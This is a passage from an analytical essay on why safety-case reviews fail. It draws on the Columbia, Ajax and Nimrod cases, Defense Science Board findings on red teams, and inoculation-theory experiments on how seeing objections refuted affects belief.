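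Rae and Alexander also count words in the NTSB's report on the Boston battery fire, which uses "compliance" 58 times and "risk" 18 times. Nearly all the mentions of compliance concern work that met the rules before the accident but looked inadequate afterwards. The count is weak evidence of what the engineers intended, because certification consists of showing compliance and a report about a failed certification would use the word often anyway. The decision on Deepwater Horizon is better evidence. The team for the extra check was already on the rig, and the staff who sent it ashore followed a decision tree too general to account for all the conditions at that well.

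Rae and Alexander think the seven conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems, and they call their causal claims cautious hypotheses. They studied no projects that ended well, so they cannot say how much any condition raises the chance of a blind review. If most organisations meet several of the conditions, meeting them is a reason to look harder at a review but does not show that the review was worthless.

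### The foam problem, closed five times

The shuttle's designers required its external fuel tank to shed no debris, but it shed large amounts on the first flight. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam called the left bipod ramp broke off during launch and struck the leading edge of Columbia's wing. The orbiter disintegrated on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Rae and Alexander identify five occasions, the last during the fatal mission, when a safety activity restored confidence that foam was not a serious danger.

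| Occasion | What had happened | How the matter was closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before mission STS-8 | The foam ramp hit the heat-resistant tiles during STS-7 | Reviewers discussed the repair but not the future risk, and "resolved" the anomaly |
| Before STS-36 | An earlier flight came back with considerable tile damage | Reviewers found no increase over previous flights and no safety-of-flight concern |
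| After STS-50 | The ramp came off and caused the largest area of tile damage so far | Integration Hazard Report 37 became an "accepted risk" |
| Before STS-113 | The ramp shed foam on STS-112 | Briefing slides called the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns" |
| During STS-107 | Foam hit Columbia's left wing | Managers concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue |

After STS-7, NASA classed the foam strike as an in-flight anomaly, which required proof that the problem did not threaten flight safety. The STS-8 reviewers instead answered the easier question of whether technicians had dealt with the damage. The STS-36 reviewers then compared new damage with old damage rather than with the original requirement, so every safe landing made the next strike look more ordinary.

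The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed to explain the earlier shuttle accident, in which Challenger broke apart during its launch in January 1986. Before that launch, NASA spent heavily on finding and managing safety issues but was very reluctant to believe that it had a real safety problem. Rae and Alexander summarise the research as showing that people applied strict standards to unfavourable risk assessments but not to favourable ones, and that second opinions displaced technical judgements. NASA changed its procedures and institutions after the accident, but the Columbia investigation board concluded that renewed faith in these changes had undone any improvement in culture.

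Before STS-113, engineers reported a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known losses of the left ramp and averaged the left and right ramps together. It also counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one, although on many of them nobody had observed or recorded the ramp's condition. A review during the accident investigation estimated the chance of losing the left ramp at 10% per flight. Over ten flights, a 1% risk per flight gives about a 10% chance of at least one loss, while a 10% risk gives about 65%.

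A rough check would have raised doubts about the 99%. Rae and Alexander list four flights before Columbia's last on which observers saw that the left ramp had come off. Four losses in about 110 flights is 3.6%, even if there were no unobserved losses. The investigation board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand" effort to make the probability look low. Rae and Alexander think a credible explanation for the calculation is that second opinions overrode technical judgements.

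Each closure then supported the next. The readiness review for STS-107 relied partly on the conclusions of the STS-113 review, which had used Hazard Report 37. That report appears to have been a single line in a hazard log. Someone who questioned the foam before Columbia's last launch could have been referred to the earlier review, and from there to a report with hardly any analysis.

On the second day of the mission, launch photographs revealed the strike. Before any analysis had begun, managers shared their belief that it posed no safety issue. A Debris Assessment Team then modelled the impact with software called Crater, which predicted dangerous damage. The team believed that Crater exaggerated damage, and used engineering judgement to reduce the estimate to an acceptable level. It had asked for outside images of the wing to reduce the uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on.

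The team had good reason to distrust Crater, because the foam strike was far outside the range of impacts against which engineers had validated it. But Crater could also have underestimated the damage, so distrusting it was no reason to believe the wing was sound. Images might have settled the question. Instead, managers asked the engineers to prove that the strike had created a danger, whereas an in-flight anomaly had required proof of safety after STS-7. When the mission's managers met on 24 January, they had little engineering discussion of the assumptions behind the analysis, and they heard little of the team's own doubts.

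Some language in the investigation board's report suggests that managers irresponsibly accepted a risk they knew about. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence for this reading in the report or its supporting documents, and treat the five activities as blind. The remedy depends on which reading is right. A better analysis might have changed the managers' minds if they believed the foam was harmless, but if they knew the risk and flew anyway, someone else would have needed the power to stop them.

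### Ajax: what the minister was not told

The shuttle's managers knew that foam came off the tank, but an approver may also receive a favourable account that omits much of the known risk. This happened in 2025 with Ajax, a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army.

The programme already had a history of noise and vibration problems. The MP Ben Obese-Jecty said in a parliamentary debate in January 2026 that an Army trials team had raised them in late 2019, but that the programme's quarterly reports did not mention them until March 2021 (Hansard, 2026). A later internal review found failings in how the ministry had handled health and safety concerns from the trials. In response, the Defence Secretary commissioned an inquiry by the barrister Clive Sheldon, published as the Ministry of Defence's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review* (2023).

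Two years later, the vehicle was up for approval. According to Obese-Jecty, General Dynamics met the criteria for "initial operating capability" in July 2025. An Ajax squadron needs this status before it can deploy on operations. The Army signed off on 15 September, and the defence minister Luke Pollard on 5 November.

Pollard did try to challenge the advice. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the day before his decision, he took the unusual step of asking five people for reassurance about safety: the official responsible for the programme, the head of defence procurement and three of the Army's most senior commanders. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*, senior ministry personnel had told him that the vehicle was "demonstrably safe".

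All five held senior posts in the organisation that was putting the vehicle forward. If soldiers' concerns did not reach that level, all five could honestly give the same wrong answer, as the successive reviewers of the 787 battery had.

Later that month, soldiers took Ajax on Exercise Titan Storm, on Salisbury Plain. Thirty-five reported symptoms of noise and vibration, and Pollard stopped all training with the vehicle. Another MP, James MacCleary, told the January debate that soldiers had vomited and shaken uncontrollably, some after 10 to 15 hours inside. The ministry linked 23 of the 61 vehicles on the exercise to soldiers with symptoms. Investigators later found that two of the 35 soldiers had symptoms unrelated to Ajax.

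Pollard ordered a review of the advice that ministers and senior leaders had received, and announced its findings on 22 January 2026. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the review found the written advice accurate in calling Ajax safe to operate. But the advice did not reflect the full range of known safety risks, particularly vibration injuries and the programme's earlier problems. Pollard said that people had raised issues that nobody passed to an appropriate level, and that inaccurate information had contributed directly to his decision. He withdrew the vehicle's operating status, and the official responsible for the programme left the role.

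Later investigations make it harder to conclude that the Army had simply approved a dangerous vehicle. In April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that Army safety investigators had found no single cause for the symptoms. Noise and vibration had been below the legal exposure limits. The investigators pointed to a combination of factors, including wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, poor air inside the vehicle, cold, and differences in training and experience. Most of the soldiers who felt ill had temporary symptoms, and everyone from the exercise had returned to normal duties.

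A panel of 51 independent experts then reviewed the evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), the panel agreed in July that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it within the correct parameters. It also made 41 recommendations on maintenance, training, noise and vibration, and environmental and psychological factors such as motion sickness. By then, trials had restarted and the Army had resumed taking delivery of vehicles.

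These findings deserve as much weight as the soldiers' symptoms, and the two are compatible. "Safe within the correct parameters" is a conditional claim, like the claim that the infusion pump is safe if a nurse hears the alarm. The condition did not always hold on Titan Storm, where some vehicles had the wrong track tension or missing bolts. The advice that Ajax was safe to operate could therefore be accurate and still omit two things Pollard needed to know: how much safety depended on maintenance and training, and whether units in the field could keep to the limits.

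In a further review published on 30 November 2026, Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, concluded that with hindsight the vehicles had been well short of the quality needed for real operations when Pollard declared them ready. This doesn't contradict the expert panel, because a vehicle can be safe within its limits and still be too unreliable to take to war. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his judgement that the programme's safety culture was "outdated and immature" and that leaders often disregarded staff concerns. But Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. He blamed optimism bias, poor communication, and failures in listening and assurance, so the risk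 could be left out of the advice without anyone deciding to conceal it.

Simcock also found many of the shortcomings that Sheldon had reported in 2023, although the programme's leadership had changed completely since then. He took this as a sign that the causes were cultural and systemic. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026), a case study in *Safety Science*, similarly argues that successive reviews and resets never reformed how the programme handled evidence, including what soldiers learned from using the vehicle.

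The finding on track tension is one example. According to Obese-Jecty, General Dynamics responded to the earlier vibration problems partly by improving the procedures for tensioning the tracks. Wrong track tension was again among the faults on the November 2025 exercise, although investigators did not single it out as the cause. The ministry now plans to pay for an automatic track tensioner, subject to trials, so that correct tension would depend less on soldiers following a procedure.

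## Why do challengers stop pressing?

A bad answer closes a finding only if somebody accepts it. In the pump example, the challenger asked about nurses and accepted a reply about loudness. Co-optation and fatigue can both lead a challenger to do this, and they need different remedies.

Co-optation means drawing a critic into an organisation's process so that the criticism loses its force. The challenger stays in the role but is no longer independent. Suppose the pump's maker thanks the challenger for number 14 and invites her to help rewrite the section on alarms. She joins the weekly project meetings, learns what a delay would cost, and drafts the sentence that lists the nurse's hearing as an assumption. When she later reviews the section, she is checking her own wording in front of people she has come to like.

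A fatigued challenger is still independent but runs out of time, standing or will. She still thinks the reply about loudness misses the point, and says so. The author sends a longer reply that cites another standard. She drops comment 14 because she has thirty others to deal with, the devices committee meets on Friday, and her manager wants to know when she will be back at her own work.

A challenger may stop pressing because they are tired or because they have been co-opted, and the challenge appears as "closed" in the log either way. More time would help a tired challenger, but a co-opted one would probably use it to improve the text of the safety case. Bringing in an outsider reduces the risk of co-optation, but an outsider may have less standing and so give up sooner.

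### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod MR2 XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, then exploded. All 14 people on board died. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, calls the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

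The danger had built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air, and in about 1979 it added a cooling system fed by the same air. In about 1989 it made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling, or leaked from a coupling, could now reach a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

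A safety case should have caught this. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team approved them. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and the nearest thing to a challenger. The project team completed the third phase itself, so the body that was supposed to check the decisions about hazards made the last ones itself. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the safety case cost £400,000.

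Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence that a rare kind of fire would not happen. If such fires struck the fleet once every 30 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be about 37%. The evidence is even weaker for fires caused by refuelling, because the permanent refuelling system was only about 15 years old in 2004. At the same average rate, the chance of 15 years without a fire would be about 61%. Thirty years without such a fire makes an average of one every three or four years very unlikely, but a fleet could easily have that record and still have a serious design flaw. The aircraft was also getting older and flying more demanding operations, so its record was an imperfect guide to later risk.

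Anyone who held this belief had little reason to read the safety case closely. The review found that the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

In 2004 BAE handed over its work in a series of meetings. The review concluded that BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, places the sign-off in a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

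QinetiQ could easily have discovered that hazards were open. If 40% of hazards are open, someone who checks ten at random has only a 0.6% chance of finding no open ones. But QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully either. It had delegated the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision.

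The project team then had to decide what to do with the hazards BAE had left open. It classed H73 as "tolerable", which the review calls plainly wrong. By then an author, an adviser and an approver had all handled H73, and none had properly assessed it.

Haddon-Cave says in the same speech that none of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were involved in drawing up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. They knew the aircraft best and might have raised the history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had come to seem normal.

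### Was QinetiQ co-opted?

The review's executive summary does not show that QinetiQ was co-opted, though its conduct looks similar. QinetiQ kept the title of independent adviser and approved what its customer wanted approved, and the review calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". But a co-opted critic starts with some independence and loses it, and the summary describes no point at which QinetiQ's staff had doubts and came to set them aside. It does not describe fatigue either, since staff who had not read a document could not have grown tired of objecting to it.

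A simpler explanation is that QinetiQ never began to challenge. The review found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and that the project team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ's staff may have thought they were there to give advice when asked, while the project team may have thought QinetiQ was checking BAE's work. In the earlier model, d was close to zero, and greater technical skill at QinetiQ could not have raised it while the reports went unread.

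QinetiQ also had commercial reasons to be accommodating. The ministry was privatising the company while BAE was writing the safety case. According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the search for a private investor began in March 2002, before the ministry and QinetiQ had agreed the terms of a long-term partnering agreement. The ministry feared that delaying the sale would hurt staff morale and QinetiQ's relationships with customers. An adviser in that position might well avoid irritating the ministry.

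The Public Accounts Committee later worried about QinetiQ's independence too, and warned in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* that the firewalls meant to protect QinetiQ's advice needed active monitoring. But the conflict that most concerned the committee arose after the Nimrod sign-off in 2004. Restrictions kept QinetiQ out of defence manufacturing contracts until April 2008, so at the time of the sign-off it was not yet competing to supply the equipment on which it might advise. Its possible conflict then was the ordinary one of wanting to keep a customer.

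The commercial background does not prove that money influenced the Nimrod sign-off. The review's executive summary mentions no pressure on QinetiQ's staff to sign, although it describes heavy financial pressure inside the ministry. At most, the background suggests that nobody at QinetiQ had much to gain from reading BAE's reports and raising objections.

QinetiQ responded to the review as though a lack of independence might have been part of the problem. It suspended the two employees named in the review and hired Robert Nelson, a former High Court judge, to investigate the criticisms, according to Aviation Week's *More Nimrod Repercussions*. Nelson had to assess how much weight the criticisms deserved and consider how QinetiQ could ensure that its safety work was independent and effective (GovConWire, 2010). On his recommendation, the company created the post of group safety director.

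### Objections to the review

BAE said the cause of the aircraft fire "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators did have to work mostly from photographs and recording equipment, because an enemy presence cut short their examination of the site and most of the wreckage then disappeared. A coroner also reached a different view of where the fuel had come from.

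The uncertainty about where the fuel came from matters less to the safety case than it seems. The review considered three viable sources: an overflow during refuelling, a leaking coupling, and a coupling damaged by a failure of the hot-air duct. In all three, the same duct ignited the fuel, and H73 was the hazard that covered it. British and American accident investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of the air force's inquiry, including the source of ignition. BAE should have assessed H73 whatever the source of the fuel, and somebody should have noticed that it hadn't.

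The review's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is less well supported. A careful author would very probably have identified the fire risk. But to prevent the accident, the ministry would also have had to pay for a repair, restrict refuelling or ground the aircraft, when it was cutting costs and needed the Nimrod for operations. In the model's terms, the review establishes that d was far too low but has to assume that b would have been high.

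A campaign page called *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* accuses the review of disregarding evidence that the airworthiness system began to fail because of an air force supply policy developed in 1987, and of dating the failure to 1998 instead. It also argues that the Nimrod project team's leader should have inherited a continuous safety case task, and that by commissioning one at all he did more to meet his legal obligations than his predecessors had.

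The page names no author, and its central claim is stronger than the support it gives. But the review cites a 1998 report on the Nimrod that fits the claim. That report already warned of a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and increasing demands, which suggests that the trouble did not start that year. If the campaigners are right, the review blamed too few people. Their argument does not defend the safety case, since they accept that the project team's staff and the manufacturer managed the task poorly.

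In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, one of the companies involved acknowledges "a number of failings" in how it applied its procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologises unreservedly. *Nimrod Review*, a statement Haddon-Cave issued in December 2009, reports that the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Acceptance does not prove that every finding was right, but neither the ministry nor the campaigners defended how the safety case came to be signed.

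### How red teams fail

Armed forces have long used red teams, which are groups that an organisation creates to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions, sometimes by playing the enemy and sometimes by arguing against the accepted view. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, examined how well red teams worked inside and outside the Pentagon. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) calls the department's record "mixed at best" and lists five typical causes of failure. The examples in the table apply these causes to the pump.

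| Cause of failure | What it might look like in the pump review |
|---|---|
| The team does not take its assignment seriously | Nobody tells the challenger what the review is supposed to settle, so she corrects the wording |
| The team loses its independence to the bureaucracy | The challenger drops number 14 because everyone seems to want the launch to go ahead |
| The team is too far from the decision | The devices committee never hears about number 14 |
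| The team has too little contact with the people it challenges | The challenger objects to a design that the maker abandoned months ago |
| The team leaks its findings | A newspaper prints number 14, and the maker stops sharing test data |

QinetiQ is an example of a reviewer not taking its assignment seriously. Members of the board's task force said they had rarely been given a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. If experienced Pentagon advisers often did not know what they were meant to find out, QinetiQ's confusion about its role was probably not unusual.

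The board describes co-optation as being "captured", and adds that a team can do this to itself, without any outside pressure, by trying to work out what its sponsor really wants. A challenger who wants to be useful, and to be asked back, may learn which findings are welcome and stop raising the others. An investigator who later looks for threats or improper instructions will find none.

A team too far from the decision-makers can stay independent and still have no effect. Its members may write whatever they like because nobody with authority has to read it. The engineers who asked for images of Columbia's wing and never got them were in a similar position.

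The board also lists too little contact as a cause of failure, so a sponsor cannot protect a red team simply by isolating it from the people it challenges. The board describes much of the difficulty as a tradeoff between independence and interaction. It wants senior support for red teams, so that people consider unwelcome findings, and a process for acting on those findings in time. It also observes that the organisations that most need a red team often have a culture hostile to one.

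All this is the board's judgement, based on examples and its members' own careers, not on measurement. The board lists causes without saying how often each one occurs or how much difference its remedies make. Exhaustion is not on the list. The board comes closest to it when it remarks that a team playing the enemy may be too weak to trouble its opponent, perhaps because it has too few resources.

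### What is known about fatigue

Challengers may well tire, but the evidence comes mainly from testimony and documents that investigators collected after accidents. Most of it concerns people managing a system rather than people reviewing a safety case.

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, lists "the few, the tired" among twelve organisational causes that the Nimrod and Columbia accidents shared. The budget figures make this plausible. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of part of the Nimrod review, records a 3% cut in the defence budget between 2000 and 2003, with assumed efficiency savings of a further 3% a year until 2004. The ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years, while repeated reorganisations changed who was responsible for what.

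A former senior RAF officer told the review that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be "on top of your budget, if you wanted to get ahead". This describes a loss of motivation more than a lack of time. An officer working under those incentives may have plenty of time to question a safety case but see no career benefit in doing so. Haddon-Cave's speech also describes a culture that rewarded conformity over asking awkward questions.

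These accounts have two weaknesses. Witnesses to a disaster have reason to blame overwork or the culture, which are easier to admit to than carelessness. The investigators also did not look for equally busy teams that kept pressing and prevented an accident. Aerossurance, which otherwise approves of the review, says that one of the review's twelve shared causes, the imposition of business principles, is not well justified. The same caution applies to "the few, the tired".

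Evidence from ordinary work is limited. The interviews by Diemert and colleagues suggest that time is short, but they do not show whether reviewers accept worse answers when they run out of it. A direct test would have someone other than the reviewers judge the answers to similar findings, comparing those closed early and late in a review, or with and without a deadline.

A small calculation shows why fatigue could matter even among conscientious people. Suppose that each time the pump's author sends an inadequate reply, the challenger has a 30% chance of accepting it. The chance that she has accepted one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, after three such replies and 83% after five. Even with a 10% chance each time, five replies would close the finding 41% of the time. Real challengers may behave differently, and some grow more stubborn with every evasion. But the exchange favours the author whenever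 a single acceptance closes the finding, because the challenger has to refuse every inadequate reply to keep it open.

Whether someone can keep refusing depends partly on their standing. A senior engineer can, without much risk, tell a committee that a question is still open. The relatively junior person who managed the Nimrod task would have had to tell an important supplier that several years of work was unfinished. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* lists the suppression of feedback and the marginalisation of knowledge gained from experience among the failures of the Ajax armoured vehicle programme.

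The timing of a challenge affects both a challenger's standing and their will to press. The Defense Science Board complains that organisations often call in a red team only after major problems appear or after they have spent too much to change direction easily. A challenger who arrives that late has to argue against the cost of the delay as well as the author's reasoning. But a heavy-handed red team that starts much earlier may kill a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

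### The case for staying close

Challengers need close contact with authors to learn what to ask, so keeping them at a distance to avoid co-optation can weaken their challenges. The pump's challenger cannot time how quickly nurses respond unless the maker lends her a pump. She cannot tell whether the analysis of drug flow is realistic without talking to the people who did it. A challenger without access tends to raise general doubts that the author can easily dismiss.

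The Nimrod case supports this reply. QinetiQ's staff failed because they knew too little about the work to have any view of H73, not because they had spent too long with BAE's engineers and come to share the engineers' view of it. More contact with BAE's reports, and with the engineers at RAF Kinloss, would have made them better challengers.

The Defense Science Board's best example is a US Navy programme that looks for weaknesses in the country's own missile submarines. The Navy set it up in the early 1970s to find vulnerabilities that the Soviet Union might exploit, and it was still running when the board reported in 2003. Its members have access to the details of the submarine programme, and the board considers this access vital. They answer directly to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme's management line and can order corrections. Stable funding means they don't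 have to please the submarine programme's managers to keep their jobs. The example shows that reviewers can have access to a programme without answering to its managers, though its long life doesn't prove that it finds the serious weaknesses.

People can also share information without sharing a conclusion. In 1998 a committee chaired by Donald Rumsfeld examined the same data on ballistic missiles as the US intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. The board offers this as an example of a devil's advocate. The committee may not have been right, but its members had used the agencies' data without adopting their view.

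The Nimrod investigation itself was close to the organisation it criticised. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. He nevertheless thinks its conclusions, and its naming of the people it held responsible, leave no doubt about its independence. They are good evidence that the ministry did not soften the review's criticism, but they cannot settle the campaigners' complaint about the years before 1998, because an investigator can be severe about one period and overlook another.

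Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to move closer to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a 2017 speech, he complained of consultants who had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. He also recalled the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". Both criticisms concern the people who write safety cases, but a challenger who has never seen the aircraft has the same handicap.

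As a remedy, he recommended that the regulator own a single case for each type of aircraft, and that the regulator and the armed services write and maintain it themselves. But a regulator that helps to write a case is badly placed to challenge it, as the pump's challenger was after redrafting the section on alarms.

The later British guidance separates these jobs. Under *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, the people responsible for operating an aircraft in service own its safety case, and the Military Aviation Authority reviews it. The authority also expects evidence of independent assurance but lets the owner choose who provides it. The provider may be a safety adviser or a team from another service, provided commercial, peer or rank pressures do not unduly influence them.

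That condition concerns pressure, so the challenger can have as much contact with the authors as the work needs. The word "unduly" is hard to apply, because the owner of the safety case chooses the challenger and may be the last to notice the pressure. For the pump, it would be more useful to ask who pays the challenger, who decides her next job, and whether the maker can end her review while number 14 is still open.

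## Does answering weak objections make people more confident?

The pump's devices committee became more confident when it saw a table of closed findings. The table's effect on its readers is a question for psychology, separate from its value as evidence.

The worry about ritual challenge is that an approver who sees objections refuted becomes surer that the system is safe, and then resists later objections, including serious ones that nobody raised in the review. Suppose that a year after the approval, a night nurse writes to the committee that she often can't hear the pump's alarm. If the worry is right, the committee will take her letter less seriously than it would have without the table.

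Psychologists separate several things that people usually call confidence. Belief is how true someone thinks a claim is. Certainty is how sure they are that their opinion is right. Resistance is how little the belief moves when someone attacks it. An experiment can find a change in one and none in the others. There is fairly good evidence that seeing objections refuted increases resistance, but much less that it increases certainty.

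### Refuting an argument before it arrives

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis published an experiment on how to protect beliefs from persuasion. They were thinking of vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. They used "inoculation" to mean becoming more resistant to arguments after seeing weak versions of them refuted.

They worked with cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear them attacked, such as the belief that it is good to brush your teeth often. Some students read arguments for the belief, some read arguments against it together with refutations, and a control group read neither. A few days later the students read a strong attack on the belief. As Fransen, Mollen and colleagues recount in *Sixty Years Later* (2023), the attack had less effect on the students who had read the refutations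 than on the others.

In this research, a "weak" objection is a reasonable argument stated briefly. In McGuire's materials on yearly visits to the doctor, for example, students read a short version of the argument that the visits would overwhelm medical facilities, along with a detailed reply. The later attack developed the same argument at length.

The first experiment showed that people are less persuaded by an argument when they have already seen it answered. People should respond this way if the answer was good. For example, a committee that has seen response times from real wards has reason to discount a later claim, made without data, that nurses are slow to respond.

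A token objection is easy to answer, and answering it doesn't address the main doubts. It can do harm through inoculation only if seeing it refuted also makes people more resistant to different objections.

### When the later objection is new

McGuire tested this in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). He had 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms. Each message supported a belief, refuted two objections to it, or attacked it with two objections. The attack used either the objections the students had seen refuted or two new ones. To hide the purpose, McGuire said he was developing a test of analytic thinking and had the students underline the main clause of each paragraph. Afterwards they rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

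The table gives the average belief when the protective messages came before the attack.

| What the students read first | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

With no protection, the attack lowered belief by 2.5 points. Refutations alone prevented nearly all of that loss when the attack repeated the refuted objections, but almost none when the objections were new.

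Token objections may still do harm when people also read supporting arguments. Students who had read both supporting arguments and refutations lost only about 1.2 points to new objections, roughly half of what the unprotected students lost. McGuire's explanation is that people pay little attention to arguments for a belief they think is beyond dispute. Seeing objections makes them realise that others could attack the belief, so they take the supporting arguments seriously, and those arguments then help them resist any attack.

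A committee that approves a safety case is in a similar position to these students. It reads supporting arguments in the safety case and learns from the log or its summary that somebody has answered the objections. The comparison is a loose inference, because the students read full refutations while the pump committee read only the word "closed".

Timing also matters. McGuire's students faced the attack within minutes of the refutations. Two earlier studies left two days or a week between the two, and in both, refutations alone gave considerable protection against new objections. In one of these studies, Papageorgis and McGuire compared refuted with new objections directly. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021), that refutation "substantially reduced the effect" of the later attack. According to McGuire,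 refutation did protect against new objections, but less than it protected against refuted ones.

He suggested that people need time to work out their own defence of something they have never had to defend. He also expected the protection to fade once they lost the motivation to do so. Approvers often get their papers some days before a meeting, about the same interval as in the two earlier studies. The night nurse's letter comes a year later, and these experiments did not cover intervals that long.

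In a 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains pooled 54 comparisons from the later literature. They found that refuting objections in advance protected beliefs just as well when the later attack used different objections, which is the most important result for token objections. They found no significant effect of threat, the sense that one's belief is open to attack. This fits poorly with inoculation theory, which treats threat as the motive for building a defence. If threat is unnecessary, a review log might protect the committee's belief even if it never worried them.

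The average effect in the meta-analysis is modest. Fransen and colleagues report a Cohen's f of about 0.21 for refutation compared with no treatment, and 0.11 for refutation compared with supporting arguments. For two groups of equal size, these correspond to differences between the averages of about 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations. Some of the pooled studies found no effect or a negative one. The analysis excludes McGuire's experiments because he reported too few statistics.

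### Repeating the first experiment

Fransen and colleagues repeated the original 1961 experiment with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan. Students at three Dutch universities first read refutations, supporting arguments or nothing. They then rated two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education, on a scale that again ran to 15. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on each belief and rated it again. The analysis covers 679 students.

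| First session | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The fall was 0.82 points smaller after refutations than after no treatment, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the falls roughly followed a bell curve, a student who had read refutations would show a smaller fall than an untreated student about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. This is a real advantage, but many students would not show it.

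Part of the smaller fall comes from a lower starting point. After the attack, the students who had read refutations believed the claims only 0.60 points more than the untreated students did. The other 0.22 points of the difference between the groups' falls arose because the students who had read refutations believed the claims slightly less beforehand, though that gap could be due to chance. The effect also depended on the topic. For education, refutation clearly reduced the fall, from 3.04 points to 1.74. For antibiotics, the fall was 1.06 points with refutation and 1.40 without, a difference that is not statistically significant.

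The way Fransen and colleagues selected students may also have made refutation look more effective than it was. They did not invite back the 188 people who rated either belief below 10, but the students gave these ratings after reading the first texts. If the objections had badly shaken some students' beliefs, this rule would have removed those students from the group that read refutations, leaving students whose beliefs were harder to shake.

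Fransen and colleagues aimed to repeat the original comparison, so their experiment does not show whether refuting one objection protects against another. The best evidence that it does is still the 1961 work with a delay and the meta-analysis.

In both experiments, reading refutations did not raise belief. In McGuire's study, students who read only refutations and met no attack had an average belief of 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who had read nothing. In the Dutch study, the corresponding averages were 12.91 and 13.13. Papageorgis and McGuire reported that refutation strengthened beliefs directly, so the evidence is mixed, but resistance to attack clearly does not depend on a prior rise in belief. McGuire noticed that supporting arguments raised belief the most at first but protected it the least later.

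An approver could therefore truthfully say that a review had not changed their view of a system, yet be harder to persuade afterwards. If this happens in practice, ritual challenge, besides creating false confidence, lowers b, the chance that a correct finding changes anything, for every doubt raised later.

### Certainty depends on how strong the attack seemed

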